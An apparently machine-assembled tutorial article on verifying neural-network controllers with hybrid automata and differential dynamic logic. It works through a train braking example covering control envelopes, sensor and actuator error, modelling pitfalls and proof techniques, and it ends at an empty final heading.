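# Hybrid automata and differential dynamic logic for control systems with neural networks

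## Hybrid systems, control envelopes and the neural network in the loop

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both in discrete steps and continuously, according to differential equations. When a computer brakes a train, for example, the decision to brake takes effect at one instant, and the train then slows down over several seconds. Software-controlled cars, aircraft, surgical robots and medical devices are hybrid systems too. Because many of them can injure people, researchers have developed ways to model them mathematically and prove that they never enter a dangerous state. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving such claims, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it.

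Some of these machines now have a neural network as their controller. A neural network usually computes one list of numbers from another in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. Networks are attractive as controllers because they can learn soft goals such as passenger comfort or low energy use, according to Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. But it is difficult to guarantee that all of a network's decisions are safe, since nobody can tell this by inspecting the weights. One solution is to prove once that every controller within certain limits is safe, and then show separately that the network stays within those limits.

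A train approaching a stopping point is an example simple enough to work through by hand. The train is d metres from a point that it must not reach, and moves towards it at v metres per second. Its controller can accelerate at A = 2 m/s² or brake at B = 4 m/s², and it makes a new decision at least every T = 0.5 s. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) uses this model with symbols in place of the numbers, and adapts it from earlier work on the European Train Control System.

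### Why tests and network analysis fall short

At speed v the train needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, which is 12.5 m at 10 m/s. Suppose it is 20 m from the stopping point at that speed and the controller accelerates for one full half-second cycle. The train is then 14.75 m from the point and moving at 11 m/s, but it now needs 15.125 m to stop. Even if the controller brakes fully from then on, the train passes the point about 2.3 seconds later, still moving at 1.7 m/s. Whether a decision is safe therefore depends on all the states that can follow it.

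A single failed test is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but successful tests are much weaker evidence that it is safe. Because d and v range over a continuum, there are infinitely many possible situations, and Platzer (2012) points out in *Logics of Dynamical Systems* that no finite set of tests can cover them all. A network that brakes correctly at 10 m/s from 20 m and from 21 m may still accelerate at some distance in between.

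Open-loop verification covers infinitely many inputs, but it analyses only the network's input-output relation, without the plant, which is the physical part of the system. A tool might prove, for example, that the network brakes whenever d is at most 15 m. The train can still overrun, because this property does not account for its stopping distance. At 12 m/s the train needs 18 m to stop, so at d = 19 m it has 1 m to spare. The property permits acceleration there, and by the time the train comes within 15 m it is too late to stop. For this reason, Teuber and colleagues hold that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of the whole system.

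Closed-loop verification analyses the controller and plant together as they act on each other, so it would catch this error. However, most closed-loop tools for neural networks cover only a bounded period, and Teuber and colleagues describe the resulting guarantees as covering seconds rather than minutes or hours. Their own example, adaptive cruise control, must be safe however long the trip lasts, so it needs infinite-time safety, meaning safety after any number of control cycles.

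### The train as a hybrid automaton

To prove anything about the loop one needs a model of it. A hybrid automaton is a finite-state machine whose states each carry differential equations, with conditions for staying and for switching. In the definition that Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, give, the main parts are these:

- Locations are the discrete states, such as "braking".
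- Each location has a flow, the differential equations that the variables obey there.
- Each location also has an invariant, a condition that must hold for the system to remain there.
- Edges connect locations. An edge has a guard, which must be true when the system takes the edge, and may have a reset, which gives variables new values.

The automaton also has initial conditions and, for safety questions, a set of unsafe states. A run alternates between letting time pass in a location and jumping along an edge. The automaton is safe if no run from an initial state enters an unsafe state.

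*The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses a thermostat to show the difference between guards and invariants. The heater is initially off, and the temperature x falls from 20 degrees according to x' = −0.1x, where x' is the rate of change of x. The guard x < 19 allows the heater to switch on, and the invariant x ≥ 18 forces it to do so before the temperature drops below 18. Solving the equation shows that the heater can switch on at any time between about 0.51 and 1.05 time units after the start, and the exact moment is deliberately left unspecified.

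The train needs two locations and a clock t that measures the time since the last decision:

```
+--------------------+                        +--------------------+
| ACCELERATE         |     true; t := 0       | BRAKE              |
| d' = -v            | ---------------------> | d' = -v            |
| v' = 2             |                        | v' = -4            |
| t' = 1             |     G; t := 0          | t' = 1             |
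| t <= 0.5, v >= 0   | <--------------------- | t <= 0.5, v >= 0   |
+--------------------+                        +--------------------+
  to itself: G; t := 0                          to itself: true; t := 0

G is the guard  d > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8
```

In the flows, the distance d decreases at the rate v, and v changes at the chosen acceleration. The condition t ≤ 0.5 forces a new decision within half a second, and v ≥ 0 keeps the train from rolling backwards when it brakes. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only when the guard G holds. The terms of G add the distance the train covers in half a second of acceleration, 0.5v + 0.25, to the distance it then needs to stop from its new speed, (v + 1)²/8. The run starts in BRAKE with t = 0, v ≥ 0 and d > v²/8, and states with d ≤ 0 are unsafe.

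Suppose the train starts 30 m from the point at 10 m/s. The guard requires more than 20.375 m, so the train may accelerate, and after half a second it is 24.75 m away at 11 m/s. The guard now requires more than 23.75 m, so the train may accelerate again, and it ends the next cycle 19 m away at 12 m/s. The guard then requires more than 27.375 m, so the train must brake. It stops three seconds later, 1 m short of the point.

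The word "invariant" has a second meaning, which matters more for proofs. In this sense, an invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Doyen and colleagues stress that this kind of invariant needs a proof, whereas the invariant of a location is an assumption built into the model. They also call the assumption an "evolution domain", which avoids the ambiguity.

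### The train as a hybrid program

Differential dynamic logic uses a text notation, the hybrid program, instead of the graph of a hybrid automaton. Platzer (2008) argues in *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* that a proof about a large system should break into proofs about its parts, and that a graph does not break up cleanly. For example, separate proofs about the ACCELERATE and BRAKE locations leave out the edges between them. The meaning of a hybrid program, however, depends only on the meanings of its parts.

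| Program | Meaning | In the train model |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | give x the value of e | `a := -4` applies the brakes |
| `x := *` | give x any real value | not needed with two fixed actions |
| `?Q` | continue if Q is true, otherwise discard the run | `?G` before acceleration |
| `x' = f & Q` | follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true | the motion of the train |
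| `α ∪ β` | run either α or β | accelerate or brake |
| `α; β` | run α, then β | controller, then plant |
| `α*` | repeat α any number of times, including zero | control cycles without a time limit |

With these operators the train becomes two short programs:

```
ctrl   =  (?G; a := 2)  ∪  a := -4
plant  =  t := 0; { d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  t <= 0.5 and v >= 0 }
```

Several operators are nondeterministic, meaning they leave open which branch runs, how long the motion lasts, or how often the loop repeats. Every possibility counts as a run, and none is assigned a probability. Platzer formally defines the meaning of a program as the set of all pairs of states in which some run leads from the first state to the second.

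The logic adds two operators, called modalities, for talking about runs. The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after all runs of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. The safety claim for the train is a box formula behind an initial condition:

```
v >= 0 and d > v²/8   →   [(ctrl; plant)*]  d > 0
```

Its general form is "initial condition implies `[(controller; plant)*]` safe". The star allows any number of cycles, so the formula claims infinite-time safety. It also covers the moments between decisions, because the plant may stop after any duration up to half a second. Every state the train passes through is therefore the end state of some run, and the box requires d > 0 at the end of every run.

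If α has no runs, the box formula [α]P is true whatever P is, because no run can violate P. A model whose tests always fail is therefore vacuously safe. To rule this out, Kabra and colleagues require a solution to always leave at least one action available, in addition to being safe. In the train model, that action is braking, which has no guard.

Diamond formulas help detect models that are safe but useless. The formula `⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ d < 1` holds if the train can come within a metre of the stopping point. With the guard G, it is true from every permitted starting state. If the controller could only brake, the safety claim would still hold, but this formula would be false for a train standing 100 m from that point.

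### One proof for many controllers

The program ctrl is a control envelope, a nondeterministic controller that lists every action permitted in each state. At 10 m/s and 30 m, it permits both acceleration and braking but gives no way to choose between them, so it can't be used as driving software. An envelope is verified once all its runs have been proved safe.

A cautious driver might accelerate only beyond 40 m, and an impatient one whenever G allows it. A network trained to save energy might follow a pattern that nobody can describe. At 10 m/s the envelope rules out only acceleration at 20.375 m or less, so any of these three controllers that meets this restriction is inside the envelope at that speed. Suppose a concrete controller makes only permitted decisions in every state. Each of its steps is then a step of ctrl. This relation still holds after we add the same plant to both and repeat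 both loops, so each run of the concrete system is a run of the envelope's system. The box formula covers all runs of the envelope's system, so d > 0 carries over to the concrete system with no new reasoning about brakes or differential equations.

Only safety carries over in this way. The diamond formula guarantees that some controller inside the envelope brings the train close to the stopping point, but the network need not be that controller. A network that always brakes is also inside the envelope, and it can stop the train far too early. Training and tests therefore still have to ensure that the network drives well.

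According to Kabra and colleagues, envelopes make it practical to verify industrial controllers that are too complex to verify directly, because the envelope models only what matters for safety. An envelope should also permit as much as it safely can, since each needless restriction excludes safe controllers. The cruise-control envelope of Teuber and colleagues allows more than the train's two actions. It permits full braking, zero acceleration under one condition, and any value between full braking and full acceleration under another. It expresses this range with the assignment `a := *` followed by a test. A network with a continuous output needs a range of permitted values like this.

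### Two traditions, and a limit on automation

The two notations come from different research communities. Hybrid automata grew out of model checking, the automatic search through all states of a finite machine. The intermediate step was timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. Tools for hybrid automata compute reachable sets, the states that a system can enter from given starting states. HyTech was the first such tool for automata with piecewise constant rates of change. SpaceEx has handled piecewise affine systems with more than 100 continuous variables, and Flow* handles nonlinear equations. Dynamic logic began as a logic for proving conventional programs correct. Platzer added differential equations to it, which produced differential dynamic logic. The provers for this logic are KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, which has a much smaller trusted core.

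Both communities face the same mathematical limit. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a given automaton can ever enter a given set of states. For hybrid automata in general it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every automaton. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves this even for very simple automata, including those whose only continuous variables are clocks and a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts. A hybrid automaton can imitate such a program with its continuous variables, so a general reachability algorithm would also decide halting.

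They also found a class for which an algorithm does exist, the initialized rectangular automata. In these automata, the rate of each variable lies in a fixed interval that does not depend on the other variables, and a variable is given a new value whenever its interval changes. The train meets neither condition, because the rate of d is −v, which depends on another variable, and v keeps its value when the train switches from acceleration to braking.

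The result means that no tool can take any hybrid automaton and always correctly determine whether it is safe. Adding a time limit does not solve this in general. Doyen and colleagues report that the time-bounded problem is also undecidable for rectangular automata, though it becomes decidable if no variable can both rise and fall. Every practical tool therefore has limitations. It may enclose the reachable set in a larger one and raise false alarms, run forever on some inputs, or need a person to supply the key invariant. It may still be possible to verify a particular system, and the train, for example, has a short proof.

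### The two obligations

With a network g in place of the driver, the labour divides as follows. The envelope must be safe, which is the box formula for `(ctrl; plant)*` above. This obligation contains all the physics and does not mention the network. And the network must stay inside the envelope:

```
for all d and v with v >= 0 and d > v²/8:
    if g(d, v) = 2  then  d > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8
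```

The second statement is an open-loop property of the network, with no differential equation and no loop. It is like "brakes whenever d is at most 15 m", except that the proof about the plant determines what the property must be. Teuber and colleagues require it only in states that satisfy the invariant used in the safety proof, here v ≥ 0 and d > v²/8, because a system that starts in those states and keeps to the envelope never leaves them. Engineers can meet this obligation while the train runs, by checking each output and braking when the check fails, or they can prove the implication for all states before the network is put in charge.

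## Modelling sampling, delay and measurement error

The guard G allows for half a second between decisions. The train model otherwise assumes that the controller reads the exact distance and speed, that its commands take effect at once, and that the brakes always deliver exactly 4 m/s². No real train meets these assumptions, so a proof about the model does not cover real trains. The usual remedy is to model each imperfection as a nondeterministic choice in the hybrid program, so that the box formula covers every value the error can take. This makes the guard stricter and sometimes changes the invariant.

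### Reacting to an event or to a clock

An event-triggered model assumes that the controller runs at the exact moment when something important happens. For the train, the event is the last moment at which braking still suffices, when d = v²/8. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, explains that evolution domains detect events. Motion has to stop before it leaves its domain, and the controller runs next. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, build a model of this kind for a car approaching a stop sign. For the train it becomes:

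```
ctrl   =  (?(d > v²/8); a := 2)  ∪  a := -4
plant  =  { d' = -v, v' = a  &  v >= 0 and d >= v²/8 }
        ∪ { d' = -v, v' = a  &  v >= 0 and d <= v²/8 }
```

An accelerating train follows the upper differential equation until d falls to v²/8, when the controller runs and can only brake. The lower equation describes a train that has passed this event, so the model does not rule out an overrun by assumption. At 10 m/s, the train may accelerate whenever it is more than 12.5 m from the stopping point. Because it can come to rest exactly at that point, the provable claim is d ≥ 0 instead of d > 0.

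Nobody can build this controller because, as Quesel and colleagues point out, it needs a sensor that measures position and speed continuously and alerts the controller instantaneously. A computer reads its sensors at intervals, and the critical instant almost always falls between two readings.

In a time-triggered model, a clock limits the time between decisions to at most T. The train model is time-triggered, with T = 0.5 seconds (`t <= 0.5`). Because T is only an upper limit, the proof also covers a controller that runs every 50 milliseconds or at irregular intervals, as long as no gap exceeds half a second. Ordinary hardware can meet this condition.

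The price is that the controller has to look ahead by a full cycle, as the guard G does. With symbols in place of the numbers, G is

```
d  >  vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
```

At 10 m/s, shortening T from 0.5 to 0.25 s lowers the required distance from 20.375 to 16.34 m, and as T approaches zero the distance approaches the 12.5 m of the event-triggered model. Quesel and colleagues warn that no constant safety margin added to the event-triggered guard is large enough for all speeds. With T = 0.5 s, the difference between the two guards is 0.75v + 0.375 m, which is 7.875 m at 10 m/s and 30.375 m at 40 m/s.

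Event-triggered models are still useful as a first draft because their proofs are often easier. The gain can be small. KeYmaera proved both versions of the stop-sign car automatically, in 85 steps for the event-triggered one and 107 for the time-triggered one. For harder systems, it helps that the event-triggered proof can be reused. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) proves a time-triggered car safe by showing that the event-triggered car is safe and that every run of the time-triggered car is also a run of the event-triggered one. The second claim holds because a look-ahead guard makes the controller run before the critical event. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gets from one model to the other through a sequence of proved transformations. An engineer can then revise the simpler model until it has a safety proof and carry that proof over to the time-triggered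 model.

### Errors in the sensors and actuators

Suppose the train knows its distance only to within 1 m. The program needs a new variable m for the measured value:

```
measure  =  m := *; ?(d - 1 <= m and m <= d + 1)
ctrl     =  (?(m - 1 > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8); a := 2)  ∪  a := -4
```

The loop is now `(measure; ctrl; plant)*`, where `measure` lets m take any value within the error bound. The guard has to use m, since the controller has no access to d. The true distance may be as little as m − 1, so acceleration at 10 m/s requires a reading above 21.375 m. The invariant d > v²/8 does not change, because it concerns the true distance. An error in the speed reading increases the required distance by more, relative to its size. If the train could be moving 0.5 m/s faster than the sensor shows, a reading of 10 m/s would require 22.03 m.

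Actuators are inexact too, for instance when wheels slip. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, separate the command u from its physical effect. If the effect can differ from the command by 0.5 m/s², the controller assigns 2 or −4 to u, and one more line precedes the motion:

```
a := *; ?(u - 0.5 <= a and a <= u + 0.5)
```

In the worst case, the train accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and then brakes at only 3.5 m/s², which raises the guard to 23.39 m. Here the error is constant within each cycle. To let it vary continuously, Quesel and colleagues replace the differential equation with a differential inequality, such as v' ≤ u + 0.5. This made the proof for their stop-sign car harder, and a person had to do 61 of its 416 steps.

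Uncertain brakes call for a similar choice. The braking of a real car depends on torque, mass, friction and air resistance. A formula with all these quantities would be more accurate, but it would add five variables, and the cost of deciding the resulting arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Quesel and colleagues therefore assume only that the braking rate lies between two bounds. If the train's brakes deliver between 3 and 4 m/s², the braking branch becomes:

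```
a := *; ?(-4 <= a and a <= -3)
```

The guard depends only on the weakest braking. Its last term becomes (v + 1)²/6, so accelerating at 10 m/s requires more than 25.42 m. The invariant becomes d > v²/6, because a train that needs 4 m/s² to stop in time may not be able to brake that hard.

### Delayed commands

A delay between a command and its effect requires a larger change to the program. Quesel and colleagues store the command in an auxiliary variable, let the plant run for the length of the delay, and only then apply the command. With a delay of up to 0.2 s, the train becomes:

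```
ctrl   =  (?H; z := 2)  ∪  z := -4
plant  =  t := 0;
          { d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  t <= 0.2 and v >= 0 };
          a := z;
          { d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  t <= 0.5 and v >= 0 }

H is the guard  d > 0.7v + 0.49 + (v + 1.4)²/8
```

Here z is the pending command, and the old acceleration a applies until `a := z`. The clock keeps running through both stretches of motion, so decisions are still at most half a second apart. In the worst case, a command to accelerate works immediately, and the next brake command arrives half a second later and takes another 0.2 s to take effect, so the train accelerates for 0.7 s. At 10 m/s it covers 7.49 m in that time and needs 16.245 m to stop from its new speed, so the guard is 23.735 m.

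The old invariant fails here. A train that is 13 m from the point at 10 m/s satisfies d > v²/8. But if it is accelerating when the controller commands it to brake, it covers another 2.04 m and reaches 10.4 m/s before the brakes act. It then has 10.96 m left and needs 13.52 m. The invariant must include the acceleration already in force:

```
d  >  0.2v + 0.02a + (v + 0.2a)²/8
```

For a braking train this simplifies to the old condition. For an accelerating train at 10 m/s it requires more than 15.56 m. The requirement on the network also changes, because the state in which its decision must be safe now includes a.

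The table compares the models at 10 m/s. All rows except the first two use T = 0.5 s.

| Model | Acceleration needs more than | Braking suffices above |
|---|---|---|
| event-triggered | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| T = 0.25 s | 16.34 m | 12.5 m |
| T = 0.5 s, otherwise ideal | 20.375 m | 12.5 m |
| distance known to ±1 m | 21.375 m (measured) | 12.5 m |
| acceleration off by up to 0.5 m/s² | 23.39 m | 14.29 m |
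| delay of up to 0.2 s | 23.735 m | 15.56 m if accelerating |
| brakes between 3 and 4 m/s² | 25.42 m | 16.67 m |

A train with the position error, the delay and the weak brakes together needs a reading above 30.15 m before it can accelerate. This is slightly more than adding the separate increases would give, because the speed gained during the delay takes longer to lose with weak brakes. At 30 m this train has to brake immediately, whereas the ideal train could accelerate twice.

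### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

If a guard is too weak, the proof attempt fails and often yields a counterexample. Other modelling mistakes are more dangerous because they make the proof succeed.

Contradictory assumptions are the simplest case. Suppose the symbolic train model assumes B > 0 and an engineer enters the braking rate as B = −4. No state satisfies both conditions, so the initial condition implies any safety claim at all. The engineer could also prove that the train always stays a kilometre from the stopping point. Looking for one concrete state that satisfies every assumption is enough to find the mistake.

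A controller can also have no available action because all its tests fail. Quesel and colleagues describe a program with one branch for speeds below 3 and another for speeds above 5, which has no runs at a speed of 4. Similarly, a train model at 10 m/s might allow acceleration only at distances above 20.375 m and braking only below 20 m. At 20.2 m both tests fail and the model has no further runs, while the real train keeps rolling. The formula `⟨ctrl⟩ true` is true when the controller has at least one run, so it is false at 20.2 m. Proving it for every state that satisfies the invariant rules out such gaps. The original train model has no such gap because its braking branch has no test.

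An evolution domain can let a safety proof succeed for an unsafe controller. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. They first put this limit into the evolution domain so that the controller would react in time. The proof succeeded, but so did the proof for a controller that always accelerated, because time in the model stopped whenever the car reached the limit. Adding d > 0 to the train's domain would have the same effect. Substituting an obviously faulty controller is a good test for this problem, since the proof should then fail. A second differential equation for the region beyond the limit fixes the problem, as in the event-triggered train. The two domains must share their boundary, because with v ≥ 0 in one and v < 0 in the other, the system could never cross from the first to the second.

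In the time-triggered train model, no time can pass once v is 0 until the controller accelerates, because braking would make v negative. This does not affect the claim d > 0, since a real train would stand still too. But if the train were too close to the point to accelerate, any claim about its state a minute later would be vacuous. The stop-sign car avoids this problem with an extra action, `?v = 0; a := 0`. The problem becomes serious if the test `?t = 0.5` is added after the plant to make every cycle equally long. A train that brakes from 1 m/s stops after 0.25 s, so its clock never reaches 0.5 and the test discards the run. The proof would then omit the final cycle of many stops, as well as all the moments between decisions.

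The last mistake is to write a model in which infinitely many switches occur in a finite time. Suppose a ball leaves the ground at 10 m/s and loses half its speed at each bounce. If gravity is 10 m/s², its flights last 2 s, 1 s, 0.5 s and so on, which add up to 4 s. Every run of a hybrid program repeats the loop only finitely often, so no run reaches 5 s, and any claim about what holds in every run at that time is vacuously true. A diamond formula stating that some run reaches s ≥ 5, where s is an added clock variable, would be false and so reveal the problem. The time-triggered train also has runs with ever shorter cycles, but these do no harm because it has runs with full cycles too. Event-triggered controllers need more care, and *Dynamic Triggering Mechanisms for Event-Triggered Control* (2013) treats whether a triggering rule guarantees some minimum time between two executions as an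 important question.

A model can also go wrong when its controller reacts several times at the same instant. Platzer describes a paddle that should hit a ball downwards before the ball rises above a height of 5. In one version, the controller could hit the ball twice at that height with no time between the hits, and the second hit sent it up again. The mistake was visible because it made the safety claim false. The corrected controller hits the ball only while it is rising.

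### Learned perception

A train might estimate its distance with a neural network that processes camera images. The model treats the network like any other sensor, so m is an arbitrary value within 1 m of the true distance d. But this bound is much harder to justify for a neural network. The test after `m := *` discards every run with a larger error, so the theorem only guarantees safety if the error never exceeds 1 m. Suppose the train is 19 m from the stopping point and moving at 10 m/s, and the network outputs 22 m. The guard allows acceleration, and half a second later the train has 13.75 m left but needs 15.125 m to stop. It passes the stopping point at about 3.3 m/s, which does not contradict the theorem because the 3 m error exceeds the bound.

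A proof about the train cannot supply the missing bound on measurement error, because the model does not include cameras, fog or dirty lenses. A larger bound is more likely to hold, but each extra metre adds a metre to the distance the guard requires for acceleration, and with a large enough bound the train would hardly ever accelerate.

Mitsch and Platzer show how a series of measurements can narrow the range of possible distances. Suppose the train brakes from 10 m/s with a reading of 13.6 m, which puts its true distance between 12.6 and 14.6 m. Half a second later it has covered 4.5 m and slowed to 8 m/s, and it needs another 8 m to stop. The new reading is 7.1 m, which on its own would allow a true distance as short as 6.1 m. However, the earlier reading and the known motion put the true distance between 8.1 and 10.1 m. Only 8.1 m fits both readings, so the train can still stop in time.

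Their method carries such an interval from one measurement to the next. A check that only compares successive pairs of readings can miss a slow drift, because the deviation can grow to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps, where Δ is the sensor's error bound. For the train, that would be 22 m after ten cycles. In simulations of a train controller with random sensor errors, the method's runtime check detected every deviation from the model and accepted about 98% of the steps that conformed to it.

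Such a check can only refute an error bound. If the second reading were 4 m, no true distance would fit both readings, so either the bound or the motion model would be wrong. But a network that always reports 3 m too much would pass the check, because its readings agree with each other. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the sensors stay within their specified error and leave the removal of outliers to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors. This assumption is strong for learned perception, since fog or glare can bias a network's estimates in the same direction for many images in a row.

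Another approach is to estimate the bound from test data. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and uses a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. They then computed the states from which the worst errors within those bounds could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. The aircraft's starting position was safe for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, it was no longer safe with the original controller, but it was safe with other settings of the controller's two parameters.

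If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, the remaining 0.32% of images would put an error outside the bound in about 6% of 20-second runs. One such error need not push the aircraft off the runway, but the guarantee would no longer apply to that run. The percentage also comes from flight simulator images, so it may differ on a real runway. Lin and colleagues correctly note that one can always choose bounds large enough to contain every error met in operation. However, nobody knows in advance how large those bounds must be.

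The worst-case analysis is a clear improvement on random trials. In a second study, Lin and colleagues simulated a rover driving in the dark, with 10,000 randomly perturbed trajectories from each starting state on a grid. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case computation found. Related work uses control barrier functions, which keep a system safe by limiting how fast it may approach the edge of a safe set. According to Lin and colleagues, an earlier version of these functions needs a fixed error bound and may not exist if that bound is too large, while a 2025 version does not need the bound in advance.

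The rover study also shows that an error bound need not be constant. The rover's position error grows by up to 0.1 m for every second its headlights are off, and switching them on resets the error to zero. Lin and colleagues used this to compute how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. This growth rate is an assumption of their model, so applying the result to a real rover would require evidence that its error grows no faster.

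## Proving an envelope safe in differential dynamic logic

A proof in dL breaks a safety claim into claims about smaller and smaller programs, until only formulas of real arithmetic remain. The ideal train, with exact sensors and brakes, is a good first case because its proof is short and uses most of the logic's rules. The claim is:

```
v >= 0 and d > v²/8   →   [(ctrl; plant)*]  d > 0
```

The same steps also produce the starting condition d > v²/8 and the guard G, so an engineer who knows neither can derive both.

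### Taking the program apart

Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, gives an axiom for each operator of hybrid programs. Four of them cover everything in the train's controller:

| Operator | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| assignment | `[x := e]P(x) ↔ P(e)` | P must hold now with e in place of x |
| test | `[?Q]P ↔ (Q → P)` | P must hold only if Q is true |
| choice | `[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P and [β]P` | both branches must be safe |
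| sequence | `[α; β]P ↔ [α][β]P` | after every run of α, every run of β must end in P |

All four are equivalences, so replacing the left side with the right side loses no information.

Loops are harder. There is an axiom that unrolls one cycle, but the loop is still there afterwards. Unrolling the train's loop ten times covers at most five seconds of driving. The loop rule uses induction instead. Someone chooses an invariant J and proves three premises:

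1. J holds initially: `v >= 0 and d > v²/8 → J`
2. One control cycle preserves J: `J → [ctrl; plant] J`
3. J implies safety: `J → d > 0`

J has to be stronger than the safety condition d > 0, because d > 0 itself fails the second premise. A train 1 m from the stopping point and moving at 10 m/s satisfies d > 0, but after half a second of full braking it is 3.5 m past the point.

The second premise assumes only J, not the initial condition, so J must contain every assumption that later cycles rely on. In the symbolic model, these include A > 0 and B > 0, which are easy to add because no step of the program changes A or B.

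### The invariant comes from the braking distance

Braking is the safest action the train has, so J should describe the states from which braking is enough. In dL this condition is `[a := -B; { d' = -v, v' = a }] d > 0`. The sequence and assignment axioms put −B in place of a. Another axiom replaces a differential equation with its solution, which leaves:

```
for all t >= 0:   d - vt + Bt²/2  >  0
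```

The left side is smallest at t = v/B, when the train stops, where it equals d − v²/(2B). After that moment the equation makes the train roll backwards, which only increases d. For v ≥ 0, quantifier elimination therefore turns the condition into d > v²/(2B). Platzer derives the same condition for a car in front of a stoplight and shows that it is necessary and sufficient. No weaker invariant can work, because outside this region even immediate braking cannot prevent a violation.

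J is therefore `v >= 0 and d > v²/(2B)`. At 10 m/s with B = 4, `d` must be more than 12.5 m. The first premise is trivial because J is the initial condition, and the third holds because v²/(2B) is never negative.

### The guard comes from one cycle of acceleration

The axioms split the second premise as follows:

```
J → [ctrl; plant] J
J → [ctrl] [plant] J                                       sequence
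J → [?G; a := 2] [plant] J  and  [a := -4] [plant] J       choice
J → (G → [a := 2] [plant] J)  and  [a := -4] [plant] J     sequence, test
```

This leaves one claim about acceleration and one about braking. Suppose G is still unknown. Kabra and colleagues permit an action when running it for one cycle preserves the invariant, so the ideal guard is the formula `[a := A; plant] J`. A controller can't easily evaluate that formula because it refers to future states, but solving the differential equation turns it into arithmetic. After s seconds of acceleration the train's speed is v + As and its distance is d − vs − As²/2. J must hold at every such moment in the cycle:

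```
for all s from 0 to T:   d - vs - As²/2  >  (v + As)²/(2B)
```

As s grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so it is enough to check s = T. Moving the terms around gives

```
d  >  vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
```

which is the guard G. At 10 m/s the three terms are 5, 0.25 and 15.125 m, and they add up to 20.375 m.

### Braking, with and without a solution

Only the braking branch remains. After s seconds of braking, the speed is v − 4s and the distance is d − vs + 2s². The train then needs (v − 4s)²/8 metres to stop, which is v²/8 − vs + 2s². Subtracting this from the distance leaves d − v²/8, the same margin as at the start. The other half of J, v ≥ 0, holds because it is part of the evolution domain. J therefore holds however long the train brakes, which completes the proof.

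This method needs a solution that real arithmetic can express. Many differential equations, even simple ones, have no such solution. Platzer's example is rotation, x' = y and y' = −x, whose solutions are sines and cosines. It is still easy to show that the distance from the centre stays constant, because the derivative of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0.

The same idea gives a second proof for the braking train. With d' = −v and v' = −B, the derivative of the margin is:

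```
(d - v²/(2B))'  =  d' - v·v'/B  =  -v + v  =  0
```

A train with half a metre to spare when it starts braking will still have half a metre to spare when it stops. Proving this doesn't require knowing how far the train travels or how long it takes to stop.

A differential invariant is a condition that can be proved to stay true along a differential equation by checking its derivative. For p > 0, the rule requires that p > 0 holds at the start and that the derivative of p is at least 0 everywhere in the evolution domain. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2018) compares this to loop induction, with the derivative in the role of the loop body.

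Unlike loop induction, which may assume J when proving that a cycle preserves it, a differential invariant proof generally may not assume the invariant when checking the derivative. Platzer shows why with the equations x' = 1 and y' = y and the condition −(x − y)² ≥ 0, which is true only when x = y. Assuming the condition means assuming x = y, which makes the derivative of the left side 0, so the check would pass. But from x = y = 2, y starts growing twice as fast as x, so the condition fails immediately.

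### Cuts, weakening and ghosts

For an accelerating train, the derivative of d − v²/8 is −1.5v. The margin shrinks, so the differential invariant rule can't prove J directly. The missing fact is that the guard left enough room for the rest of the cycle. If r = 0.5 − t is the time left until the next decision, this fact is:

```
C:   d  >  vr + r² + (v + 2r)²/8
```

At the start of the cycle, r is 0.5 and C is the same as G. The difference between the two sides of C has derivative zero during acceleration, so C is a differential invariant. A differential cut then adds C to the evolution domain, which is sound because the train never leaves C. Differential weakening discards the differential equation and proves J from the evolution domain alone. Since r and v are nonnegative in that domain, C implies d > v²/8.

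Cuts can also refer to starting values. In a proof about a parachutist, *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2023) uses the cut v ≥ v₀ − gt, where v₀ is the initial velocity and g is gravity. Platzer shows that some true properties of differential equations cannot be proved by differential invariants without differential cuts, whereas a cut in ordinary logic is a lemma that can always be eliminated by writing a longer proof.

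Ghost variables make more properties provable. Suppose a train coasts without brakes and air drag reduces its speed according to v' = −0.1v. The train keeps slowing but never stops, so v > 0 should be provable, but the derivative of v is negative and no cut on v alone looks promising. The solution is to add an imaginary variable y with y' = 0.05y, with its starting value chosen so that vy² = 1. The derivative of vy² is −0.1vy² + 0.1vy² = 0, so vy² stays equal to 1, which is possible only if v is positive.

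The new equation must be linear in the ghost variable. If the equation were y' = y², with y = 1 at the start, y would become infinite after one second. The combined system would have no runs beyond that time, so one could seem to prove false claims about what the train does later.

### What completeness promises

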